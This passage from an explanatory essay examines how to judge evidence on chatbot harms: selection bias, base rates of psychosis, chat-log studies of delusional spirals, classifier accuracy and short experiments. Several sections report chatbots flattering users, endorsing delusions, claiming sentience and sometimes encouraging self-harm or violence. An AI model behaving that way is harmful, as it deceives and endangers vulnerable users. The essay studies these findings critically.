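Finally, the people who collect reports also select them. A journalist usually wants a striking story, and a lawyer needs a serious injury and someone to sue. A support forum for people harmed by chatbots attracts people who believe chatbots harmed them. SPIRALS, a research group from Stanford and three other American universities, asks visitors to its website, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" This is a sensible way to learn how harmful conversations develop, but not how common they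 are. Axios instead selected for good experiences by asking its readers how they found AI most useful.

Modest preferences at each filter compound quickly. If people with dramatic stories are twice as likely as others to get through each of four filters, the ratio of dramatic to ordinary stories will be 16 times as high in print as among users.

### How much one report should change a reader's mind

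Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to allow for these filters:

odds after the report = odds before × (probability of the report if the effect is real ÷ probability of the report if it isn't)

A report is evidence for an effect only to the extent that a reader is more likely to see it if the effect is real than if it is not. How much more likely depends on both what the person said and how the report reached the reader.

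Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that long-term chatbot use dulls some people's concentration and that it has no effect. If the effect is real, three in every 100 long-term users will say that AI has dulled their concentration. If it isn't, one in 100 will still say so, perhaps because they are tired. The reader picks one long-term user at random, and she says that AI has dulled her concentration. Her report is three times as likely if the effect is real, so the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the reader should now think the effect is 75 per cent likely to be real.

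Suppose that a journalist wants such a story and can ask up to 1,000 users. She is almost certain to find one whether or not the effect is real, so the ratio is very close to 1 and her article should leave the reader's estimate at 50 per cent, even if it quotes the same woman saying the same words. Knowing how many users she asked would help, since she would need to ask about 33 on average if the effect is real and 100 if it isn't, but articles seldom include that number.

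The formula also applies when there are no reports. If a harm is so gradual that no one recognises it, no one will report it, whether or not it exists. The ratio is again 1, so the lack of complaints is not evidence that the harm is absent.

### How many users would fall ill anyway?

Some of the most alarming reports are about people who became psychotic (lost touch with reality) after long conversations with a chatbot. We can't judge what the number of such reports means without knowing how many users would have become psychotic anyway.

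Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies from many countries and estimated that 26.6 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. The studies came out before ChatGPT existed, so it can't have affected the estimate. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). If ChatGPT had no effect on psychosis, the number of users falling ill in a year would be:

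1,200,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = 319,200

That is about 6,100 people a week, all of them regular users of ChatGPT at the time.

This calculation assumes that the 1.2 billion users are separate people who use ChatGPT all year and fall ill at the average rate in Jongsma and colleagues' review. None of these assumptions is quite true. Radar Digital explains that OpenAI's published counting method can count one person more than once, for example if they have two accounts, and that there is no reliable estimate of the number of distinct users.

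The rate is also uncertain because the studies were mostly European, covered people aged 18 to 64, and varied widely in their results. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* found 31.2 new cases per 100,000 people a year in eastern England. The table shows how the answer changes with some of these assumptions.

| Assumption | First episodes a year |
|---|---|
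| 1.2 billion people, 26.6 per 100,000 | 319,000 |
| Low end of Jongsma and colleagues' range (22.0) | 264,000 |
| High end of their range (31.7) | 380,000 |
| Rate in eastern England (31.2) | 374,000 |
| Only 800 million separate people, at 26.6 | 213,000 |

Users' ages could raise the figure further. *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis* used two sets of primary-care records. Men between about 21 and 40 developed psychosis at a rate of 96 per 100,000 a year in one set and 51 in the other. For men between about 63 and 81, the rates were 25 and 32. *Risk of Diagnosed Adolescent-Onset Non-Affective Psychotic Disorder by Migration Background* found a rate of 136 among teenagers in British Columbia whose families had not recently migrated, even though it counted fewer kinds of psychosis. Its authors note that this is higher than most studies find. We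 can't calculate a precise total, but under any of these assumptions, hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users would develop psychosis each year even if ChatGPT had no effect.

A count of public cases is therefore very weak evidence of whether chatbots cause psychosis. If chatbots had no effect and one case in 1,000 became public, there would be about 319 public cases a year. If chatbots doubled the risk, causing 319,000 extra illnesses a year, but only one case in 2,000 became public, the count would be the same. The calculation leaves out people who went through a delusional spiral but never had a psychotic disorder, so it can't be used to estimate how many such people to expect.

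The details of a case can be more informative than the count. A patient's weekly use of ChatGPT is not evidence here, because everyone in the calculation used it weekly. A delusion about ChatGPT is only slightly better evidence, since people who are becoming ill may build their delusions out of whatever occupies them. A transcript would be much stronger evidence if it showed that the chatbot was the first to suggest the false belief, the person doubted it, and the chatbot talked them out of the doubt, because such transcripts would probably be rare among people who were going to fall ill anyway. But strange messages sent to a friend before the person first used a chatbot would suggest that the illness began without it.

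### Who hands over their chats?

Researchers can sometimes measure selection. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. According to Stanford University (2026), they recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Participants could also donate their chat histories, and 237 (21 per cent) did. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

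People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing on average. But those whose main purpose was companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, and they also had lower wellbeing. Loneliness may therefore explain some of the link, so the finding doesn't show that companion chatbots make people unhappy. The way people described their use also depended on the question. Only 11.8 per cent chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51 per cent used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbots.

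Zhang and colleagues could compare people who donated their chats with those who didn't, because both groups had answered the survey. The table converts their estimates into changes in the odds of donating, holding the other characteristics constant.

| Characteristic | Change in odds of donating |
|---|---|
| Being single | +49% |
| More self-disclosure (per unit) | +46% |
| Longer use (per unit) | +28% |
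| Higher wellbeing (per unit) | −17% |
| More intensive use (per unit) | −43% |

The last four figures use the study's own scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable, but their directions are informative. The donated chats came disproportionately from people who were single, had used the chatbots for a long time, confided more and felt worse. Zhang and colleagues write that donors used the chatbots more intensively, but their estimates suggest less intensive use.

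About 80 per cent of the donated sessions involved emotional or social support, but that figure may not hold for all users, because people who confide a lot and feel unhappy probably seek more support than others do. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for such differences with a Heckman model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results to match. They estimated that likelihood from length of use, gender, age and relationship status, but left out self-disclosure, intensity and wellbeing, all of which predicted donation in their other analysis. A Heckman model can partly allow for missing factors, but only under assumptions that are hard to check, so some of the bias may remain. It also can't account for users who had already quit Character.AI or never joined Prolific.

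### Eighty thousand volunteers

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude about what they wanted from AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries. When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81 per cent said yes.

A random sample that large would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But these people were volunteers. If users who had benefited were three times as likely as others to take the interview, the true share among all users would be about 59 per cent. Having ten times as many volunteers recruited in the same way wouldn't change that estimate, because a larger sample reduces random error but not selection bias.

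The invitation appeared as a pop-up on Claude's website, so people who had given up on Claude were unlikely to see it. Anthropic acknowledges that the interviewees were active users who had found enough value to keep using AI. It also notes that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries, which may have encouraged positive answers.

People who take part also choose what to mention. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude rated how much more productive each person seemed to have become. Forty-two per cent gave no clear indication, and 3 per cent reported no gain or a loss. Of those who gave a clear indication, about 95 per cent reported a gain. Someone whose productivity hasn't changed has little reason to bring it up in an open conversation, so the true share among these volunteers could be well below 95 per cent. If everyone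 in the unclear group had gained nothing, it would be 55 per cent.

A large set of interviews is much better at showing what is possible than what is typical. One interviewee, a mute office worker in Ukraine, built a text-to-speech tool with Claude to talk to friends in almost real time, a use few researchers would have thought to put on a questionnaire. The interviews can also help researchers decide where to look for harm. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average interviewee to report witnessing cognitive atrophy, the loss of mental skills through relying on AI. Anthropic presumes they saw it in their students. Teachers may well notice a decline that students miss in themselves, but a teacher with 100 students also has many more chances to see one.

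### Finding out who is missing

A better study starts with a sampling frame, a list of the people or records from which researchers draw their sample. If they draw at random, enthusiasm and grievance can't affect whom they ask, although both can still affect who answers. The size of the resulting error depends on how many people don't answer and how different they are:

error = share who don't answer × (average among those who answer − average among those who don't)

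Suppose 20 per cent of the people who answer a survey say that AI has harmed them, and 10 per cent of those who don't answer would say the same. If 91 per cent respond, the true figure for the whole group is 19.1 per cent, so the survey is almost right. If 3 per cent respond, the true figure is 10.3 per cent, and the survey's result is nearly double that.

In August 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed members of its panel of randomly selected American adults about AI, and 5,410 of the 5,961 people it approached took part, or 91 per cent. But many others had declined to join the panel or had since left it, and the response rate including them was 3 per cent. That is close to the roughly 2 per cent of people who answered METR's emails for its survey of technical workers. A low response rate makes a large error possible, but if the people who refuse have had the same experiences as those who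 answer, their absence causes no error.

Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans included people who don't use AI, unlike its interviews with users. The polling company YouGov set quotas for characteristics such as age and education and weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting corrects for a shortage of older people, but it doesn't correct for a shortage of people who dislike online surveys if they differ from respondents in ways the weights don't cover.

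Researchers can also sample records instead of people. To study how users seek personal advice, Anthropic drew one million Claude conversations and filtered them to about 639,000, each from a different user. Users could be included without volunteering or recognising a harm, but heavy users were still more likely to be included because they had more conversations to draw from. A conversation also seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards.

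For a rare outcome such as psychosis, a comparison group would help more than further testimonials. Suppose researchers compare 1,000 people who have had a first episode with 1,000 similar people who have not, and find that 400 of the first group and 300 of the second used a chatbot daily in the previous year. The odds of daily use would be about 1.6 times as high in the first group. That would be a reason for concern, but people in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly and withdraw from their friends, and so turn to chatbots more. Dated chat records would help show whether the daily use began before the first symptoms.

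Researchers should take their cases from a population register that covers all health care in an area, where one exists. Jongsma and colleagues found that such registers gave higher rates of schizophrenia and some other disorders than studies that counted people arriving at a particular service. Few registers are likely to record how much a patient uses chatbots, so researchers would have to add that information. A website where people report AI harms, which may also be called a registry, would miss everyone who never noticed a harm, blamed something else or preferred not to report it.

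## What do chat logs show that users do not report, and what do logs miss?

Researchers have often used logs to check people's memories of how much they use AI, but chat logs also preserve the wording and order of messages, whether or not the user noticed a harm. This record matters most for delusional spirals, in which a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other over a long exchange, because the user's judgement was unusually poor during the period they are recalling.

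### Nineteen people's messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose relatives had reported it. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation. One person's log had 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total, while another's had 125. Where the model was known, most messages came from chats with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model.

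One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, building on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, and decided to notify space agencies. Another began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A third believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so no one could interview that person about what happened.

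To count what the messages contained, the researchers read samples and drew up 53 codes, which they cut to 28. Each code labels something a message might do, such as endorse a delusion or claim that the chatbot has feelings. They then had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read every message along with the three before it and score how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. They counted a code as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the most sensitive codes and a few others.

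On average across the 19 people, 15.5 per cent of a user's messages endorsed a delusion, and 21.2 per cent of the chatbot's messages claimed or implied that it was sentient. Averaging by person keeps the longest logs from dominating the results. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent of its messages. Users can't be expected to report such figures, because people don't keep count over thousands of messages.

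The logs also show which kinds of messages tended to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same stage. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply absorbed may be more likely to express romantic interest.

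Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in another 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged violence in a third of these cases according to most passages in Moore and colleagues' paper, but in 17 per cent according to one passage.

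### How far to trust the coding

To test the language model, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code. Half were messages the model had flagged and half were random. The model agreed with the majority of three human judges 77.9 per cent of the time, but two judges who answered at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

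The model applied the code in 53 per cent of cases and the human majority in 34 per cent, so they would have agreed about 49 per cent of the time by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement gives a kappa of 0.566, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The human judges agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613 on a similar measure, so the task was hard for people too.

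The model's mistakes were mostly false alarms. It missed only 8 of the 191 messages that a majority of the human coders flagged, but it wrongly flagged 116 others. Among the 280 random messages, the model flagged 49 and the humans flagged 25, which means many of the published rates are probably too high.

Some rates are much more reliable than others. The model's labels matched the humans' on 19 of the 20 messages checked for claims of sentience (κ = 0.886), but on only 14 of the 20 checked for delusions in users' messages (κ = 0.40), so the 21.2 per cent figure for sentience claims is more reliable than the 15.5 per cent figure for delusions. Humans confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages the model flagged for grand significance, so 37.5 per cent is likely to be far too high. They confirmed 3 of 10 flags for encouraging violence. The researchers checked by hand every user message flagged as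 suicidal or violent, but not every flagged chatbot reply, so the chatbot may have encouraged violence less often than they report. Twenty messages per code is too few to calculate a precise correction.

### What people say afterwards

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. The team recruited them from an online community for such people and talked to each for 60 to 90 minutes, according to the study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026). By April 2026, the study had grown to 15 participants. Moore and colleagues say that many of the people whose logs they analysed also gave interviews, which corroborated the logs.

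The interviews provide more information than the logs about why people kept using the chatbots and how it harmed them. Participants often started with practical tasks, and one said a "resource tool" had become a place for emotional venting. Another saw the chatbot as a shortcut to being seen and remembered. People described losing sleep and money, straining their relationships and rejecting their families' concerns. Some publicised their theories or pursued patents. A log would include these things only if the person told the chatbot about them.

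People could also describe how they later saw the experience. One concluded that they had simply been wrong, and another would not give up chatbots because they were too useful for work. One had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, as Jeremiah did with her frustration, so the chatbot may have supplied part of that person's explanation.

The interviews and logs both show people developing grand theories with a chatbot that praised them, coming to think it was sentient, and in some cases growing romantically attached to it. The interviewees therefore probably did not invent the flattery. But the two studies share participants and some researchers, so they do not independently confirm a general pattern.

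Logs are more useful for establishing what people thought at the time. By November 2025, when the interviews began, the press had been reporting on "AI psychosis" for months, and participants belonged to a community that discussed it. When one participant says the chatbot was planting "seeds of grandiosity", the phrase may have come later than the experience. In one log, by contrast, a user challenged claims about AI sentience with articles and the opinions of people they knew, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence. Someone who ended up believing the chatbot could easily forget having argued with it.

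Neither study can show how common spirals are, because both recruited people who said they had been harmed. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so all 19 people seemed deluded because of how the logs were selected. The studies also cannot establish that chatbots caused the delusions, because neither had a comparison group and the logs came without diagnoses or medical outcomes. The chatbots were sycophantic in over 70 per cent of their messages, but that category includes encouragement and restating what the user said, which a chatbot may do just as often when helping someone with a spreadsheet.

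Chats from ordinary users would make a useful comparison. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 Americans who were paid to share them, containing more than 1.1 million prompts. If researchers applied the 28 codes to histories like these, they could find out which behaviours are typical of spirals and which are typical of chatbots in general. Paid volunteers are also a selected group, but they did not volunteer because a chatbot had harmed them.

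Medical records can also identify people who never volunteered for a chatbot study. In a review that Moore and colleagues cite, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. They did not analyse transcripts. A chatbot will usually appear in case notes only if the patient mentions it or the psychiatrist asks, so the count could miss many cases. It could also include patients who would have become just as ill without using a chatbot.

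### Who influences whom?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate users' influence on chatbots from chatbots' influence on users in delusional spirals, using the same 19 people's logs. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. It labelled 15.3 per cent of the users' messages as doing so, compared with 28.6 per cent of the chatbots'.

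The researchers then built a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely. The influence is strongest at first and fades with each turn:

influence after *t* turns = β × e^(−λ*t*)

Here β is the initial strength of a delusional message's influence and λ is the speed at which it fades. If another delusional message arrives before the last one's influence has faded, their influences add up. The model measures influence in log-odds, a scale on which adding 0.69 doubles the odds that a message will be delusional.

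| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average built-up influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's reply, but the effect had almost vanished three turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Its effect on its own later messages accumulated most, on average roughly tripling the odds of another delusional message. One likely reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the earlier conversation, which includes its own false claims.

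Mehta and colleagues compared this model with one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. The two-way model fitted the logs far better, but with 390,447 messages, even a modest influence would be easy to detect. The average influence of 0.38 would raise the chance that a typical user's next message was delusional from about 5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

The result is about prediction and does not establish causation. Statisticians say that one thing "Granger-causes" another if it improves on predictions made from the other's own history alone, but both could depend on something else. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening discussing faster-than-light travel, for example, delusional messages from both will cluster that evening because of the topic, even if neither is persuading the other. The labelling could add to the pattern, because the language model labelled each message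 with the three preceding ones in view, and a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured causes could explain the pattern and that their labels describe messages, not beliefs. They could not settle the question by experiment, because trying to make people delusional would be unethical. Their results are evidence against the idea that the chatbots in these logs merely echoed their users, but can't show that any of the 19 people would have stayed well with a more sceptical chatbot.

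### Conversations that users like

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations, randomly sampled from one week in December 2025, and found that people at first approved of harmful ones. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or with its tools. They published their classification instructions so that others could use them on different chatbots.

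Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things about reality, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In most cases, they could measure only the potential for harm. Suppose a woman asks Claude to write a message ending her relationship and sends it unchanged. This creates the potential for harm because Claude has made a personal decision for her about what to say. If the message is exactly what she meant to say, she hasn't actually been harmed in this way. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor's power over a patient, which is dangerous only if the doctor uses it against what the patient considers their own interests.

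One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

| Possible harm | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements not the user's own | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
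| Actions against the user's values | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations with moderate potential as well as severe, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the one for severe potential.

In a test, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that would include a rating of "severe" for a moderate conversation. Moderate potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations. If the model wrongly rated one in ten of these as severe, those errors would make up about half of all its "severe" ratings. The rates are therefore better read as rough estimates than as exact counts.

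To find out what users thought, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A user who tells Claude "you've opened my eyes" would presumably also say in a survey that AI had helped her, and a researcher who had only the survey would count her as a success.

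The ratings don't show that people prefer to be misled. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Sharma and colleagues also note that the ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user might have rated a chat well for its helpful first half, even if it later went wrong.

Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". But the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, so low ratings are to be expected. The study also can't estimate how often people regret sending AI-drafted messages, because someone who was happy with the result would not have counted as a case of actual harm.

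Some users who adopted false beliefs ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of those who acted on such beliefs still expressed belief afterwards rather than regret. The detailed description of this group is a computer-written summary of about 50 cases, although the rate in the table implies around 720 in the whole sample. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, and a person who changed her mind a month later would have little reason to reopen the old chat and say so. The finding is good evidence that people can act on a false belief without yet recognising that it is false, but it doesn't show much about how long such beliefs last.

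The true figures for actual harm could be higher or lower than those Sharma and colleagues report. They say their figures are likely to be lower bounds because many people never tell Claude what happened next, and the method does miss those people. But a classifier can also mistake fiction, sarcasm or a sensible decision for harm.

### How many users show signs of distress?

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. Another 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

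ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent would be 560,000 people. Jongsma and colleagues' rate implies only about 4,100 *new* cases of psychosis a week among 800 million people. This gap is not evidence that ChatGPT makes people psychotic, because OpenAI's figure also includes people who have been ill for years, people with mania and people flagged by mistake, and it can include the same person every week.

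To produce the estimates, OpenAI defined worrying conversations, reviewed the definitions with outside experts and ran a detection system on real traffic. The company explains that a system sensitive enough to catch many rare cases will also flag people who are well. Suppose 500 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 80 per cent of them finds 400. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else, it adds about 300 false alarms. The published figure would then be about 700 per million, or 0.07 per cent, which is 40 per cent too high, and more than two in five flagged users would be false alarms.

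OpenAI did not publish the error rates needed to correct its estimates. It reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether ChatGPT's answers were appropriate, but they were not judging whether users were ill. OpenAI also warns that its figures may change substantially as it refines its methods, so a later rise or fall might not reflect a change in users.

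Even a perfect detector would count only people who show their distress in a chat. It would miss a man with severe delusions who uses ChatGPT only for recipes. It would also count a woman who tells ChatGPT she is suicidal, even if she had been suicidal for months before she first used it. The estimates are most useful as evidence that many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, whatever the cause.

### Do usage reports leave out half of conversations?

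Outsiders can seldom check such figures because companies hold the logs. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes the computer scientist Anka Reuel on companies' information about how people use AI: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven existing sets of conversations whose users agreed to share them.

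Scott reports in *AI Observatory* that when researchers applied the filtering method from Anthropic's index of AI use to the Observatory's own data, it removed 48 per cent of the conversations. Those removed were disproportionately about health, relationships and adult topics. In 2026, the Observatory became the source of a broader claim that usage reports filter out about half of real conversations. But the finding doesn't show that Anthropic's filter removes 48 per cent of Claude's real traffic, where the mix of conversations may be different, and it doesn't apply to other companies' reports.

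Ready Thoughts' blog post *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study Just Proved* (2026) says that health and relationships made up 44.2 per cent of conversations in the Observatory's data and 31.2 per cent in Anthropic's published figures. The second figure does not match Anthropic's own chart for the 1.5 million conversations, in which health and relationships each made up less than about 8 per cent. The categories may differ, or Ready Thoughts may have misread what the Observatory compared.

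The underlying criticism still holds, because a report designed to track work can give a poor picture of private life. Sharma and colleagues' study did cover relationships and health, so the 48 per cent figure is no reason to dismiss its results. Other exclusions could matter more for detecting harm. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's report on ChatGPT use left out users under 18, people who had deleted their accounts and people who had opted out of having their chats used for training. Someone who deleted her account after a frightening experience would be missing from the data.

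Independent collections also have selection problems. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes WildChat, a public set of over a million conversations that researchers gathered by offering free chatbots to people who agreed to have their chats published. The chatbots were on a website for sharing AI models, so the users were probably more technically skilled than average. People who know strangers may read their messages may also leave out the most revealing ones.

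Companies sometimes let outside researchers study their chat logs, but usually without letting them read the messages. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), academics helped design categories for 249,834 Claude conversations, and Anthropic ran the analysis. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a similar arrangement, in which researchers received counts and summaries but not the conversations. Withholding the messages protects users' privacy, but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the software misclassified a joke as a delusion.

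### What happens outside the chat

Researchers who read chat logs may still not see the whole exchange. A ChatGPT user can ask for a new answer or edit an earlier message, which creates another branch of the conversation. Moore and colleagues analysed only one branch of each conversation. If a user rejected four cautious answers before getting an enthusiastic one, that branch might contain only the enthusiastic answer. They also left out instructions and background information that users can't see but that may affect the chatbot's replies.

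People may also use several chatbots, or discuss a chatbot's advice with friends before acting on it. A log from one service will miss most of this. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company had lacked information about Claude's effects outside the chat. To help fill this gap, the company launched a survey in April 2026 that asked people how they thought AI was changing their work.

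A log can't establish what someone felt or believed, either. A user who types "I love you" to a chatbot may be in love, acting out a story or testing how it responds. One of the 19 people began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a character. The log shows that this person's messages changed, but it may not show when the belief began. The person might not know either, though an interviewer could at least ask what they did after closing the chat and whether they told anyone.

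Logs also cannot show what would have happened without AI. Marta's chat history could show that she used AI every day and asked for more summaries as the year went on, but not how well she would have concentrated without a chatbot. It might, however, include a run of messages at four in the morning about a baby who wouldn't sleep, which would point to a cause of her poor concentration that she never mentioned to the interviewer.

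## What have controlled experiments found about AI use over weeks and months?

To find out how well Marta would have concentrated without a chatbot, researchers could randomly assign half of several hundred analysts to use one for a year and the other half to go without, and test everyone before and after. Actual experiments have been much shorter, lasting from minutes to a few months. But they do test versions of three claims that long-term users often make about AI: that it has weakened their abilities, that they have come to depend on it, and that it is slowly influencing them.

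### Loneliness and emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial run by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants rated their loneliness, how much they socialised with other people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and how problematic their use had become.

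According to the revised paper, the version people were assigned made no significant difference to any of these outcomes. An earlier MIT Media Lab summary had linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence, so articles based on the first version of the paper may report effects that the researchers no longer claim.

This result doesn't show whether chatbots affect loneliness, because everyone in the trial used one. The researchers could compare the versions with each other but not with having no chatbot. If every version had made people lonelier by the same amount, the result would have been the same.

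People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they were given. This is the trial's best-known finding, but it doesn't show that heavier use caused those outcomes, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and let people decide how long to use it. Suppose 100 people start out equally lonely. During the month, 20 of them go through a break-up, become lonelier and start talking to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day. The other 80 carry on as before and use it for five minutes a day. At the end, the heavy users are lonelier, even though the chatbot had no effect on them. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't remove this difference, because they all started out equally lonely.

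Heavy use may also have made people lonelier, for instance by replacing evenings with friends. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that the trial's design can't establish the effects of factors such as time spent. A different trial could do so by assigning some people to use AI for half an hour a day and others for five minutes or not at all. A user who says "the more I talk to it, the lonelier I get" is describing a pattern that the existing trial also found, but its results don't show whether her heavier use or her loneliness came first.

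### Forgetting one's own essay

Harder apparently cited the MIT experiment behind the phrase "cognitive debt." In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays using ChatGPT, another could search the web without AI, and the third had no tools. Each person had 20 minutes to write an essay in each of three sessions, while an EEG headset recorded electrical activity in the brain. After each essay, an interviewer asked them to quote a sentence from it without looking.

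| People who quoted correctly, out of 18 | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| Web search | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| No tools | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The first-session gap is too large for chance to plausibly explain, even in a study this small. It nearly closed in the second session, when people knew the question was coming, and the remaining gaps are small enough to be chance. The paper nonetheless describes correct quoting as "universally low" in the ChatGPT group. A better reading is that people don't memorise sentences they didn't write unless they have a reason to. If a debt were building up, the gap should have grown with each session.

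ChatGPT users were also less likely than people who had no tools to feel that the essay was their own. In the first session, nine of the 18 ChatGPT users claimed full ownership and three claimed none, while 16 of the 18 people without tools claimed full ownership. Only six of the web searchers did, although they could quote their essays well, so feeling ownership of a text and remembering it don't always go together. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that people may have been reporting how much of the essay they had written. If so, their answers were accurate and don't indicate that their minds had weakened.

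The evidence on whether the effects last comes from a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. The nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and the nine who had used no tools now used ChatGPT. According to the detailed results, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users could quote their new essay correctly, compared with one of the nine who had switched to ChatGPT. So recall depended on the tool people used that day rather than the one they had used before, which is evidence against a lasting effect on memory. But the paper's abstract reports better recall among the people who switched to ChatGPT. Stanković and colleagues noticed that the paper contradicts itself on this result, which can't be used as evidence of lasting harm until the paper's authors resolve the contradiction.

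The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Connectivity, a measure of how activity in different parts of the brain is linked, was generally weakest in the ChatGPT group. When this group wrote without ChatGPT in the fourth session, its connectivity was higher than the no-tools group's in the first session but lower than that group's in the third. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as under-engagement. But this was the ChatGPT group's first unaided essay in the study, so the no-tools group's first essay seems the fairer comparison, and by that comparison the ChatGPT group's connectivity was not low. The ChatGPT group had also written on the topic before, which could have raised or lowered its connectivity.

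Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study would have needed about 159 people to be reasonably sure of detecting a medium-sized effect. They add that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they allowed for false positives. They also note that lower connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or less motivation, and they see no strong evidence that ChatGPT made people perform worse.

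### Learning less and giving up sooner

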